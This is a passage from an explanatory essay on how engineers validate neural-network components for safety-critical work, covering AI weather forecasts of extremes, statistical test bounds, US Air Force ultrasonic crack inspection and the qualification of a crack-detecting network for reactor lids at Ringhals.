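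Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) tested how these models handle weather beyond anything in their training data in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. The journal version, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), defines a record as a value more extreme than any at the same place in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. Each record covers one square on the map at one time, so a single heatwave can produce many.

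Across all weather in 2020, the learned models generally had smaller errors than HRES, although Pangu-Weather did worse on temperature. For record-breaking weather, HRES did better than all of them at nearly every forecast range. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. They also tended to make errors on the same events, possibly because they were trained on the same data.

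Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models have trouble extrapolating. In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that much of the apparent weakness came from how the models were compared. The learned models in the earlier study each gave a single forecast and were trained to minimize the average squared error. The best forecast by that measure is the mean of the possible outcomes. If 36°C and 42°C are equally likely, the best forecast is 39°C, which is below a record of 40°C even though there is an even chance of breaking it. HRES instead calculates one possible course of the weather, which may include the extreme.

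Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that show a range of possible outcomes, using heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, were higher than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble. For the learned ensemble WeatherNext2, the figure was 9–17%. The learned ensembles also gave more accurate probabilities for records.

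A known failure mode can become much less frequent once someone corrects for it. Meteorologists already know that physics-based ensembles tend to be too narrow, and they have a standard statistical correction. When Wessel and colleagues applied a version fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, the share of records above the whole ensemble fell to 9–16%, about the same as for WeatherNext2. However, the corrected forecasts implied too many records (only 72 occurred for every 100 implied), and the learned ensembles still scored better overall.

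The results depend partly on what counts as the true temperature. Two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contained 622,799 and 795,818 heat records but shared only 317,268. The learned ensembles clearly won when judged against one reconstruction, but results were mixed against the other. Against measurements from weather stations, the learned ensembles still missed fewer records, but the gap was smaller. There, 50–52% of records were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based forecasts. The study covers one year and one variable, and Wessel and colleagues don't rule out problems with extrapolation.

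*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) again used single forecasts and found that the ranking depends on how heavily a test penalises false alarms. HRES missed 47% of the heat records in 2022, while the learned model Aurora missed 73%. But 65% of the heat records that HRES forecast didn't happen, compared with 29% for Aurora.

The residual-risk formula can use these percentages to show which model is the better choice. For every 1,000 heat records, HRES missed about 469 and raised 990 false alarms, while Aurora missed 732 and raised 112. HRES therefore avoids 263 misses but raises 878 more false alarms. If only the number of each error matters, HRES is the better choice when a missed record is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. A hospital preparing for a deadly heatwave might well set the ratio above 3.3,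 while an ice-cream seller might set it lower.

The evidence supports the claim that the single forecasts Zhang and colleagues tested were better on average but worse on extremes. It does not support the same claim about the newer learned ensembles on heat. Learned components can also have predictable failure modes. The single forecasts' weakness on extremes was partly predictable, because anyone who knew that the models were trained to minimize squared error could have listed "understates extremes" in an FMEA before the first forecast.

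### When testing can replace a list

An engineer doesn't need to know why a component fails if tests show that it fails rarely enough. Suppose it fails with probability *p* in each trial. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3/*n*

If a component has no failures in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/*n*. A component with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing the test. If an inspector finds the scratch on all 3,000 scratched parts in a trial, the factory can be 95% confident that the inspector misses no more than one in a thousand. That bound covers all failure modes, listed or not, so the factory can do without a list of known failures.

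Testing also works for inspectors that miss some defects, as most do. If one misses 300 of 10,000 defective parts, its true miss rate is probably between about 2.7% and 3.3%. The Air Force uses trials to estimate probability of detection (POD), the chance that an inspection finds a flaw of a given size.

The method stops being practical when failures must be extremely rare. To show with 95% confidence that a component fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers need about three billion hours (340,000 years) without a failure. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) includes tables that imply 4.6 billion hours for 99% confidence.

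In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one. They also examined ways engineers might hope to avoid such long tests.

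Repairing faults as they appear and predicting the final failure rate from the improvement so far takes too long when the target rate is very low. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last fault that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, because each remaining fault shows up less often than the one before. Combining separately written programs doesn't solve the problem either, since no feasible test can show that they fail independently at such low rates.

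Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that make decisions rarely but can be tested quickly. A flight-control program may process ten inputs a second, so a billion hours contains an enormous number of them. If a system needed to make only one decision a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take about 16 days. They doubted that this would help much in practice, because slow systems often need longer calculations and someone must also check that every answer is right.

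Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* after considering evidence from testing, trends in repairs, backup systems and good engineering practice. Combining these kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim than any one alone, but they found that the result could still fall short of what some systems needed by several orders of magnitude. Society could then accept a system with limited confidence in its safety, openly relax the requirement, or refuse to use the system.

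In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier work and thought its basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but this moved the doubt to the simulator and the program that checks the answers. The limit on what tests can show depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can realistically collect, and they denied having fixed it at a figure such as one failure in 10,000 uses.

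These arguments concerned ordinary hand-written software, so they apply to hand-engineered components too. Such components may still have an advantage in evidence other than testing. Littlewood and Strigini point out that proofs and careful design are mainly evidence that a program contains no faults at all. That may be a reasonable hope for a very short program, but not for a network that already misses 3% of defects.

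### Whether the tests resemble use

The 3/*n* bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions in which people will use the component. Photographing 30 scratched parts a hundred times each doesn't produce 3,000 independent trials. The test must also detect every failure. If the person checking the results overlooks the faintest scratches, the inspector will seem better than it is.

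Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the past mix of inputs must be identical to the future mix, not just "very similar". They describe software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches on a hidden maintenance mode. The old records contain no example of that combination. If it occasionally occurs in a new application, the software will occasionally fail, however many million hours it has run without trouble. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software didn't depend on satellite positioning. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

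*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) includes the expected mix of inputs in its measure of reliability for learned components. Suppose a network misses 1% of scratches on matte parts and 10% on shiny ones. In a test where 5% of the scratched parts are shiny, it misses 1.45% overall. If half of next year's scratched parts are shiny, it will miss 5.5%. The factory can calculate this before the new parts arrive, but only if someone has already discovered that shininess matters and measured the two rates separately.

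## Ultrasonic crack inspection in the US Air Force

In 2004 the US Air Force began using software with a neural network to look for cracks in the wings of its C-130 transport aircraft. Neural networks had already outperformed human inspectors at a similar task on another aircraft, the C-141. The Air Force still combined the C-130 network with written checks and human review, and its research laboratory continues to recommend that combination.

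An ultrasonic probe sends a short pulse of high-frequency sound into the metal and records the echoes. Sound reflects from any surface where metal meets air, so a crack returns an echo, and the delay shows how far away it is. But fatigue cracks tend to start at bolt holes, and the edge of a hole also returns an echo. If the sound travels at 3.1 millimetres per microsecond, the echo from a crack tip 1 millimetre nearer the probe than the hole arrives only about 0.65 microseconds before the hole's own echo. A tight fastener makes the crack's echo harder to distinguish, because some of the sound enters the fastener and comes back out, often at about the time a crack's echo would arrive.

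### Probability of detection

The Air Force judges an inspection by its probability of detection (POD) at each crack size. To estimate it, a team inspects specimens with cracks of known size, along with uncracked ones to count false calls. The team records either only whether the inspection found each crack (a hit-or-miss trial) or how strong the signal from each crack was (a signal-size trial). The Department of Defense's guide to these trials, *MIL-HDBK-1823A* (2009), sets a minimum of 60 flaws for a hit-or-miss trial and 40 for a signal-size trial, according to Eric Lindgren of the Air Force Research Laboratory in *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics* (2023).

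AFGROW's *Sample Size Requirements*, part of an online handbook on damage-tolerant design, explains why hit-or-miss trials need more cracks. A crack that any inspection would find, or that none would, adds almost nothing to such a trial. The useful cracks are those of middling size, and the team doesn't know which sizes those are until it has run the trial. A recorded signal is informative over a wider range of sizes. (AFGROW recommends at least 30 cracks for a signal-size trial, fewer than the Department of Defense's 40.)

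Suppose the signal averages 40 units per millimetre of crack, individual cracks scatter around that average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 units, and the software reports a crack whenever the signal exceeds a threshold *T*. For a crack of length *a*,

POD(*a*) = Φ((40*a* − *T*) / 10)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations above its middle. With a threshold of 50, the inspection finds half of all 1.25-millimetre cracks and 90% of 1.57-millimetre ones. Lowering the threshold to 40 brings the 90% size down to 1.32 millimetres, but more noise will then cross the threshold and cause false calls.

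A simpler trial uses cracks of only one size. If the true POD at that size were 90%, the chance of finding 29 out of 29 cracks would be 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047. Since this is below 5%, a team that finds all 29 can claim a POD of at least 90% with 95% confidence. With 28 cracks the chance would be 0.052, which is slightly too high. This is the exact version of the 3/*n* bound, and it also requires independent trials. A team that misses one crack can't inspect the same set again and claim a sample of 58, because AFGROW counts different cracks, not repeated inspections.

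### The C-141 weep holes

Small "weep holes" in the internal stiffeners of the C-141's wings let fuel spread through the wing during flight. Fatigue cracks grew from these holes, some upwards and some down towards the wing surface. When an inspector works from below, the hole blocks the direct path to a crack at the top, but a sound wave can creep around the edge of the hole and reach the crack.

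*Detection of cracks in weep holes using neural networks* (2000) describes how Aldrin, Cheng and colleagues automated the inspection. They simulated echoes from cracked holes with a physical model and checked the simulations against experiments. They then trained networks on both simulated and measured signals, and tested the procedure on measured signals covering the expected range of hole sizes and crack lengths.

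A probability-of-detection (POD) study published in 2001 compared the networks with inspectors who interpreted the data themselves. The networks detected cracks significantly better, made fewer false calls and took less time. *Intelligence Augmentation for Aviation-based NDE Data* (Lindgren, Aldrin and Forsyth, 2022) plots the results separately for top and bottom cracks up to 0.1 inches (2.5 millimetres) long, so the comparison included small cracks that are hard to detect.

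This task suited a learned component. The wing had many holes of nearly the same design, the cracks grew in two known directions, and the developers could use the physical model to generate examples that would have been expensive to make in metal. They could also list much of what would vary in service, whereas the scratch checker's engineers could not list how next month's metal would vary.

### The C-130 spar cap

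The C-130 inspection was harder because inspectors could reach the cracked part, a spar cap, only from the outside, and the holes still contained their fasteners and sealant. A spar cap is a load-bearing strip along one of the wing's main beams. The software tracked how each echo's arrival time changed as the probe moved, because echoes from a crack and a hole may arrive together at one probe position but at different times at others.

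The developers at first planned to show the inspector only a red or green light for each hole. As the Air Force began to adopt the software, people asked why whenever it reported a crack. The developers then added more specific feedback, including codes for scans too poor to judge, and trained inspectors to recognise a known type of false call.

| Known problem | Response |
|---|---|
| The echo from the hole is too weak | Code −1: increase the amplification and scan again |
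| The recording cuts off the echo from the hole | Code −4: widen the scan range and scan again |
| Certain severe combinations of structure and fastener occasionally cause a false call | An inspector looks at the raw scan for the known pattern |

The codes rely on the engineers' knowledge that a hole should return an echo in every scan, whether or not it is cracked. If that echo is very weak, the probe may have poor contact with the wing, and the echo from a crack could also be too weak to see. A green light would then be misleading, because the network would not have received a proper signal. Engineers can write this check without understanding the network.

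The third row shows that a learned component's failure mode can become predictable once people have used it enough. The developers only had to recognise the conditions that led to false calls and teach inspectors what the resulting scans looked like. They didn't have to explain how the network's internal numbers produced those calls.

Lindgren reports that the developers refined the software on more than 2,000 inspection opportunities, using mock-ups and parts taken from aircraft. They validated it in a full probability of detection (POD) study before deployment. Contractors collected the scans and checked their quality. If the software reported a possible crack, an engineer made the final decision.

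### Rules, physical models and learned classifiers

The Air Force laboratory groups its inspection algorithms into three kinds. Rule-based algorithms follow the same steps as experienced inspectors, physical models calculate the signal a particular flaw should produce, and learned classifiers find patterns in labelled examples. Lindgren says that successful tools have often combined at least two of these.

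Software can use a physical model to estimate a crack's depth from a signal. It guesses the depth, simulates the signal that such a crack would produce, and adjusts the guess until the simulation matches the measurement. For cracks in bolt holes, the laboratory combined this approach with rules and measured data, using eddy currents (small electric currents that a coil induces in metal) instead of ultrasound. The depth estimates had an average error of 8.5% for holes with little variation. The laboratory had yet to address skewed and out-of-round holes, which the engineers could predict would be a problem because the model assumed a particular hole shape.

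The laboratory's tool for composite panels relies mainly on rules. Manufacturers must scan the entire wing or fuselage skin when it is made of layered composite, and they commonly reject it if the layers have separated over an area more than 6.35 millimetres across, or if pores make up more than 2% of the material. The scans contain far more data than inspectors can comfortably read. The tool follows an inspector's steps through three views of the data: the echoes at one point, a slice through the panel, and a map of the panel from above.

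Suppose sound travels through a 6-millimetre panel at 3 millimetres per microsecond. The echo from the back wall takes 4 microseconds to return. If the layers have separated 2 millimetres down, an echo appears after 1.3 microseconds, and the back-wall echo weakens or disappears. If the panel is just thinner there, the back-wall echo comes early but stays strong. A separation and a thin spot can look alike on the map from above, but a rule that checks both echoes can distinguish them, and the inspector can see which measurement led to the decision. Lindgren says the tool has greatly sped up inspection, but the figures are not public.

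Learned components can do this job too. Argonne National Laboratory describes a network, trained on thousands of annotated ultrasonic scans from the manufacturer Spirit, that highlights areas for inspectors to examine. Factories that scan every panel collect a lot of data, so examples are less scarce than they are for cracks in old wings. But Argonne's team confirmed the network's accuracy by comparing its results with scans that experts had already reviewed, which can't reveal a defect that both the network and the experts missed.

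### Small training sets

Training data on aircraft cracks is scarce partly because the Air Force repairs them. If many aircraft develop the same crack, engineers usually modify or replace the part before many examples accumulate. Lindgren and colleagues add that maintenance crews don't always cut open and examine a repaired location, so the crack's true size may remain uncertain.

Lindgren counts up to 22 factors that can affect the signal from a crack at a simple joint between two metal sheets, including the tilt of the hole, the fit of the fastener and the material of any spacer. If each factor had only two settings, there would be 4,194,304 combinations. Simulation can supply data for some of these, as it did for the C-141, but in *Aviation-Based Nondestructive Evaluation Data Analytics* (2023) Lindgren warns that fully validating a simulation would take a similar amount of real data.

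In the slides *Intelligence Augmentation for Aviation-based NDE Data* (2023), Lindgren showed how a shortage of data can affect a network, using a test by researchers at the University of Utah. They trained a small network on between 50 and 14,000 examples and added random noise at levels from zero to a tenth of the signal's strength. They repeated each setting 50 times, drawing different examples from a pool of 15,000. The network started with the same weights every time, so the differences between runs came from the data.

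More examples and less noise reduced the average error. With small training sets, some runs had errors far above the average even without noise. Lindgren compares these outliers to large cracks that an inspection misses.

The comparison is loose because the network estimated stress intensity factors, which describe how strongly a load concentrates at the tip of a crack, and the data contained no ultrasonic scans. Each outlier was also a whole training run with a high average error, not a single large crack that a generally good network had overlooked. A POD trial would probably expose a network that performed badly overall, because the team would be testing that particular network. The experiment is good evidence that a small training set makes the result depend on luck, but it is little help in estimating how often a network that has passed its POD trial will miss a large crack.

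### The largest crack that an inspection could miss

Lindgren argues more broadly that safety depends on the largest flaw an inspection could miss, not the smallest it can find. This follows from how engineers plan inspections. Under NASA's rules for spaceflight hardware, for example, engineers assume that a part contains damage just too small for the inspection to detect, and must show that the part will still survive its service life. For aircraft, they calculate how quickly such a crack would grow and schedule the next inspection before the crack becomes dangerous.

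Suppose a crack doubles in length every 1,000 flight hours and the part breaks when the crack reaches 16 millimetres. A 2-millimetre crack takes 3,000 hours to reach that length, so if an inspector misses it, inspecting every 1,500 hours gives the Air Force another chance to find it. But if an inspector misses an 8-millimetre crack, the part will break after 1,000 hours, before the next inspection. Being able to find half of all 0.5-millimetre cracks would not prevent this failure.

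A standard POD trial is poor at detecting such rare misses. If a network misses one large crack in 500 because of an unusual fastener, it has an 89% chance of finding all 60 large cracks in a trial. The usual analysis also assumes that POD rises with crack size, so the fitted curve puts the POD for very large cracks close to 100%. That assumption is reasonable when cracks are missed because their echoes are small, but not when the recording has cut off the part of the signal where the echo should be, since this can hide a large crack as easily as a small one.

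Pooling results can also hide a weakness. In an example in *MIL-HDBK-1823A*, an analyst wrongly combines data from four different disks. The resulting average curve gives a single crack size of 0.132 inches (3.4 millimetres) for 90% detection with 95% confidence, but the curve doesn't describe any of the four disks.

Lindgren is right that a good average result leaves the most dangerous misses largely untested. But that alone is no reason to prefer rules or people, who can also miss large cracks. In the C-141 trial, the inspectors detected less. Lindgren and colleagues think people are typically much better than algorithms at recognising outliers, but their example is the US tax agency's decision to stop using facial recognition, which is weak evidence about ultrasonic echoes.

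How much the C-130's extra safeguards helped depends on where they acted. Suppose 2% of scans have weak or cut-off signals, and the network finds half of the cracks in those scans and 95% in the rest. The overall probability of detection (POD) is then 94.1%. If the codes flag all the bad scans and the crew repeats them properly, POD rises to 95%. The gain is small, but repeating the scans removes a cause of misses unrelated to crack size.

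If the engineer sees only the holes that the software reports, they can confirm or overrule those reports but can't recover a crack that the network missed. If they correctly confirm 98% of the real cracks that the software reports, the overall probability of detection (POD) falls from 95% to 93.1%.

The engineer's review does remove false calls, which matters because most holes are sound. If the software wrongly reports cracks in 1% of sound holes, 1,000 of them will produce about ten false calls, and each could ground an aircraft while someone investigates. Review is a sensible safeguard against these delays, but it doesn't address Lindgren's worry about missing large cracks.

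To address that worry, a person would have to look at some of the scans that the network passed. A random sample of one scan in 100 would include a particular missed crack only 1% of the time. It would be better to choose scans by a known condition, such as a tight fastener or an unusual repair, but that requires a list of the conditions under which the network is likely to fail.

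## A learned model approved for nuclear reactor inspection

In 2025 the Ringhals nuclear power station in Sweden started using a neural network to look for cracks in its reactor lids. The network goes through all the ultrasonic data before an analyst does. Nobody has a full list of the cracks it might miss, but it received the formal approval that Swedish rules require for such an inspection, largely because it found every flaw in a blind test. Ringhals is therefore a strong case for accepting a learned component without a complete list of its failure modes.

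### The inspection task

The lid of a pressurised water reactor is a thick piece of steel with 60 to 80 small openings, called penetrations. Metal tubes pass through them so that operators can control the nuclear reaction. EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) describes how people inspect the penetrations. EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute, is a non-profit that helped develop the Ringhals network. According to the article, the inspections became more urgent in the 2000s, when stress corrosion cracks turned up in a nickel alloy used throughout these reactors.

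Inspectors move an ultrasonic probe over the inside of each tube. One part of the probe sends sound into the metal and another part receives it. Some of the sound, called the lateral wave, takes the shortest route, just under the surface. If there is a crack, some sound also spreads out from its tip and arrives after the lateral wave. The delay shrinks as the probe approaches the crack and grows as it moves away, so the tip appears as an arc in the scan. A crack on the inner surface also disrupts the lateral wave.

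One reactor head produces the equivalent of four miles of data. The signs of a flaw may take up a quarter of an inch, or about one part in a million. Analysts work through the data in shifts around the clock, because the reactor is shut down while they do it. At an estimated 90 minutes per penetration, 80 penetrations take 120 hours.

People miss flaws under these conditions. At one American plant, inspectors overlooked or misjudged cracks in several inspections in a row. Czeszumska (2025), in *Applying AI in the Nuclear Industry*, lists the well-known reasons for missed flaws: fatigue, distraction and the lack of an independent review. These failure modes are predictable but expensive to prevent. A second independent review doubles the work, and few people can concentrate on nearly identical scans for 90 minutes without interruption. The network at Ringhals was an alternative to human inspectors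 with these weaknesses.

### Inspection qualification in Europe

Many European countries approve nuclear inspections through a process called qualification. The general method comes from the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), and the current version is the *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026).

The plant operator first specifies the part, the flaws that inspectors must find, and how well they must find them. ENIQ considers qualification impossible if nobody can specify the types and positions of the flaws. Qualification therefore always starts with a list of what can go wrong with the reactor, but an inspector may still fail in ways that nobody has written down.

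The operator or the inspection company then writes a technical justification, which collects the evidence that the inspection works. A panel of experts called the qualification body assesses it and usually asks for trials on test pieces with deliberate flaws. The inspectors know where the flaws are in an open trial and must explain their results, but they aren't given the locations in a blind trial.

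Test pieces are expensive and can reproduce only a small fraction of the flaws that might occur. Engineers therefore test a few of the worst cases and use physics to argue that the others will be easier to find. For example, a flat crack reflects sound much as a mirror reflects light, so tilting it by 10° turns the echo by 20°. Suppose the echo gets steadily weaker as it turns away from the probe, and the procedure requires inspectors to report every echo above a fixed strength. If they can find a crack tilted by 10°, they should also find one of the same size tilted by 5°, because its echo is stronger.

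This argument doesn't work for a neural network, because a stronger echo doesn't guarantee a higher score. A network might find the crack at 10° and miss the one at 5° because the training data contained many examples of the first and few of the second.

### Recommended Practice 13

ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), also known as Recommended Practice 13, adapts the qualification process to learned components. ENIQ expects the case for such a component to depend more on experiments than on physical reasoning, and doesn't ask developers to justify every parameter. Developers must freeze the model before qualification, after which the qualification body can treat it like any other software.

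ENIQ still requires developers to describe their algorithm in enough detail for others to assess how it might fail, because different algorithms can fail in different ways. Developers must also describe the training data and show that it covers the flaws on the operator's list. ENIQ pays particular attention to overfitting, in which a model does well on the data its developers used but fails on new flaws. An overfitted model may miss a signal that a human inspector would have noticed.

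Traditionally, the worst-case flaws are those that give poor signals for physical reasons, such as their depth or angle. For a learned model, ENIQ suggests that flaws with few examples in the training data may also be worst cases, even if people find them easy to detect. Although developers can't list every flaw that a network will miss, they can count the training examples of each known type and include the rare types in the test.

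Qualification usually involves an open trial of the procedure and a blind trial of the inspectors. ENIQ recommends a single blind trial for a learned system, so that developers can't adjust the model to suit the test. The trial can include flaws smaller than those the inspection has to find. If the model finds those as well, the qualification body knows that the model has some margin.

How much the developers must prove depends on what the model does. ENIQ distinguishes four uses.

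| Use of the model | What the analyst does | What needs qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Second check | Analyses all the data independently | Arguably nothing, unless the model's results influence the analyst |
| Support | Analyses all the data, with alerts from the model | The model, because its alerts influence the analyst |
| Partial replacement | Analyses only the areas that the model flags | Detection and position; also type and size if the model estimates them |
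| Full autonomy | Nothing | Detection, position, type and size |

ENIQ concludes that even a model used as a second check needs qualification in practice, since an analyst who knows that the model will check the work may not stay independent of it. Responsibility changes most with partial replacement, because from then on nobody may ever look at a crack that the model doesn't flag.

The fifth issue of the ENIQ methodology, dated April 2026, changed almost nothing for learned models. It adds Recommended Practice 13 to a list of guidance in an appendix. Elsewhere ENIQ still calls a procedure unsuitable for qualification if its decision steps are "not described in full detail". A qualification body that took this literally would reject every neural network. ENIQ's reason is that the results could depend too much on the experience of an individual expert. A frozen network gives the same answer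 whoever runs it, so it meets the purpose of the rule but not its wording.

### The EPRI trials

Trueflaw, a Finnish company that originally made cracked samples for testing inspectors, developed the network with EPRI. According to Virkkunen (2025), Trueflaw's chief executive, they had little data and few flaws to work with. Trueflaw built the model in 2020, and in 2021 the model found all the flaws in a set of qualification data. Trueflaw had some relevant experience because the testing company Dekra had been using a similar tool on hollow axles since 2019.

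In the technical brief *AI-Assisted Analysis of Ultrasonic Inspections* (2022), EPRI explains how the developers made up for the shortage of data. They used scans from retired reactor heads, new heads and practice pieces, and added artificial flaws to the scans. The real flaws available for training all ran along the tube, so the developers used artificial examples of cracks running around it. They could identify this gap in advance and test whether they had filled it.

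EPRI tried the model on four sets of data.

| Data | Share flagged for review | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American plant where inspectors had repeatedly missed or misjudged cracks | 13% | Flagged every flawed region |
| New reactor head with 65 penetrations | Under 1% | The data contained no flaws |
| Field trial on 78 penetrations | 5% at first, 2% after retraining | Same findings as the ordinary inspection |
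| Mock qualification | 13–59% | Flagged every flawed region |

The mock qualification used more than five times the data of a normal American one. It included cracks running around the tube, along it and at an angle, so it tested the gap in the training data directly. The share flagged was high because the test pieces contained far more flaws than a real reactor. The old scans from the American plant may be even more persuasive, since they allow the network to be compared with human inspectors on real cracks. The network flagged cracks that qualified inspectors had more than once failed to identify. But the comparison favours the network, because it was made at a plant where inspectors had done badly.

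During the field trial in early 2022, EPRI's analysts used the network alongside the plant's regular inspectors, without sharing results. When they first ran it on data from the previous shutdown, it repeatedly flagged a harmless feature at the end of the tubes. They retrained it on site with three files from that shutdown and checked that it still found the flaws in a benchmark set. The share of data it flagged fell from 5% to 2%. In the new inspection, a person had to read only 463 feet of data instead of 4.4 miles, and the analysts spent about four minutes on each penetration.

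On-site retraining quickly fixed a known problem, but a plant that freezes its model gives up that option. Retraining after qualification would produce a different model from the one the qualification body approved, so the plant would have to either put up with the unnecessary flags or go back to the qualification body. For an inspection this important, it is reasonable to accept some extra reading in order to know that the test results still apply.

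According to EPRI Journal, the network flagged an average of about 3% of the data across the field trials, even though its developers had tuned it to flag too much rather than too little.

### Approval at Ringhals

Vattenfall's *PBM2 edition 6E* quotes Swedish rules that require operators to inspect reactor pressure vessels with qualified systems. Vattenfall, which runs Ringhals, wanted to use the network as the primary examination tool, with analysts reviewing data only after the network had screened it. Leif Esp, a programme manager at EPRI, called this "kind of an aggressive first step". A more cautious operator might have started by using the network as a second check, but Vattenfall wanted shorter shutdowns, and having analysts still read everything would have saved little time.

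Ringhals had no suitable test pieces, so EPRI sent some from the United States, and the Swedish qualification body reviewed them and judged them appropriate. In the blind test, the network went first and had to flag every known flaw. A single miss would have ended the test, because analysts who looked only at the flagged areas could not have found the missed flaw. The network flagged every flaw, and the analysts then took their part of the test with the flags and the complete data. All of them passed.

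Trueflaw's *Nuclear Industry First AI Powered Ultrasonic Inspection in Ringhals, Sweden* (2025) announced the first use in June. The inspection company Wesdyne carried out the work, and analysts made the final decisions.

At first the analysts didn't trust the network and rechecked all the data themselves. Within several days they were confident it wasn't missing anything, and in the second shutdown they relied on it from the start. According to EPRI Journal, this reduced inspection time.

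Rechecking everything was sensible, but the analysts could learn little from it about how often the network misses cracks. Suppose a reactor head contains two cracks and the network misses 5% of cracks. It will flag both cracks in about 90% of such heads, and the analysts will find no missed cracks. If the head contains no cracks, even a very poor network will miss none. The recheck was better evidence that the network ran properly on Ringhals's own data and didn't flag too much of it.

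The blind test is much stronger evidence because the test pieces contain many flaws. A test of this size can't show that misses are extremely rare, but human analysts also qualify by finding flaws in test pieces. Because the probe, the scanning procedure and the shape of the tubes are specified in advance, the task changes little and the tests can closely resemble the real inspection.

### Tests for the US regulator

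A different Trueflaw model had less impressive results when Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) tested it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). This model looks for flaws in another kind of part, dissimilar metal welds, which join pipes and nozzles made of different metals. Analysts have to examine these welds from several angles, and each angle produces its own set of scans.

In *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) scanned test pieces using the same procedure that had produced the model's training data. Most of the flaws in the test pieces were cracks made by repeated heating and cooling. The model detected 92.5% of the flaws and missed three. The 95% bounds on its probability of detection were about 81% and 99%. Elen and colleagues report a false-call probability of 44% and a precision of 0.44. A few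 of the false calls were marks of up to 2 millimetres that looked like flaws.

PNNL received a newer version that summer, which found all the flaws but made more false calls. A lower reporting threshold alone could explain this, though the developers may also have improved the model in other ways. The earlier version missed three flaws and had a 92.5% detection rate, which implies a test set of 40 flaws. If the newer version was tested on the same 40, its perfect score shows with 95% confidence only that it would find at least 93% of similar flaws.

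These tests don't measure the Ringhals network, which does a different job. Elen writes in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* that PNNL still planned in 2025 to evaluate models for head penetrations. The tests do show that success on one part of a reactor doesn't guarantee the same success on another, even when the same company builds both models. ENIQ's practice of qualifying each inspection separately guards well against assuming that it does.

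Elen and colleagues describe a separate research network that researchers trained on scans of a steel plate with four saw cuts. When they tested it on one specimen, a section of pipe with three fatigue cracks, it detected none of the 128 flawed samples, even though the deepest crack went through 66% of the pipe wall.

The type of flaw is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the failure. The network had trained on saw cuts and never on fatigue cracks, but it detected 262 of 270 flawed samples from another pipe section, which had three fatigue cracks and four saw cuts. Someone who knew only that the network had trained on saw cuts could have predicted trouble with fatigue cracks, but not that it would do well on one pipe and fail on the other.

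A network trained on one plate would not be used in a nuclear power station, and other methods can do better. In *Assessment of classification results of welding defects on UT testing signals*, Miorelli, Bannouf and colleagues (2025) reduced the scans to a small number of informative measurements, then used a program to choose among several learned models. Their method worked well on three specimens kept out of training. Recommended Practice 13 would also have caught the failed network, because the blind test would have included fatigue cracks as worst cases, and the training data had none.

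### False calls as an early warning

Once a model is in use, a plant can't easily measure how many cracks it misses, because real cracks are rare. ENIQ recommends watching the false-call rate. If the inspection data starts to differ from the training data, the model will probably get worse at everything, and the mistakes will show up first on sound metal because there is much more of it.

Suppose an inspection produces 100,000 short pieces of data, two of which contain cracks, and the model normally flags 3,000 pieces. A worn probe then changes the signals, and the model now misses 20% of cracks and flags 13,000 pieces. It still has a 64% chance of flagging both cracks, and if it misses one, nobody will know. But an analyst will notice the 10,000 extra flags on the first day and can ask what has changed.

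In an encouraging example from EPRI's trials, most of the scans from the American plant where cracks had been missed came from an inspection set-up that was rare in the training data. The network still flagged every flawed region, but it flagged 13% of that data overall, well above the 2–5% in the field trial. That increase would have given the plant a warning before the network started missing cracks.

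The failed research network is a counterexample. On the first pipe section, it detected no flaws and made no false calls on the 352 unflawed samples. On the second section, it detected 97% of the flawed samples and again made no false calls. An engineer who watched only the false-call rate could not have told which section the network had failed on.

Whether the warning works seems to depend partly on the type of model. The researchers trained another network on the same plate to detect anything that differed from normal metal. On the second pipe section, it detected 268 of 269 flawed samples but also flagged 183 of 327 sound ones. This network made many false calls on an unfamiliar pipe, as ENIQ would expect, whereas the classifier could fail without making any. Developers should therefore test the warning by giving the model unfamiliar data and checking whether false calls rise before misses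 do.

A plant should also investigate when the network suddenly flags much less than usual. If a network that normally flags 3% of the data flags nothing, something has probably gone wrong. A smaller fall is harder to interpret. In the field trial, the share of data flagged fell from 5% to 2% because the network had improved.

### The remaining steps to full autonomy

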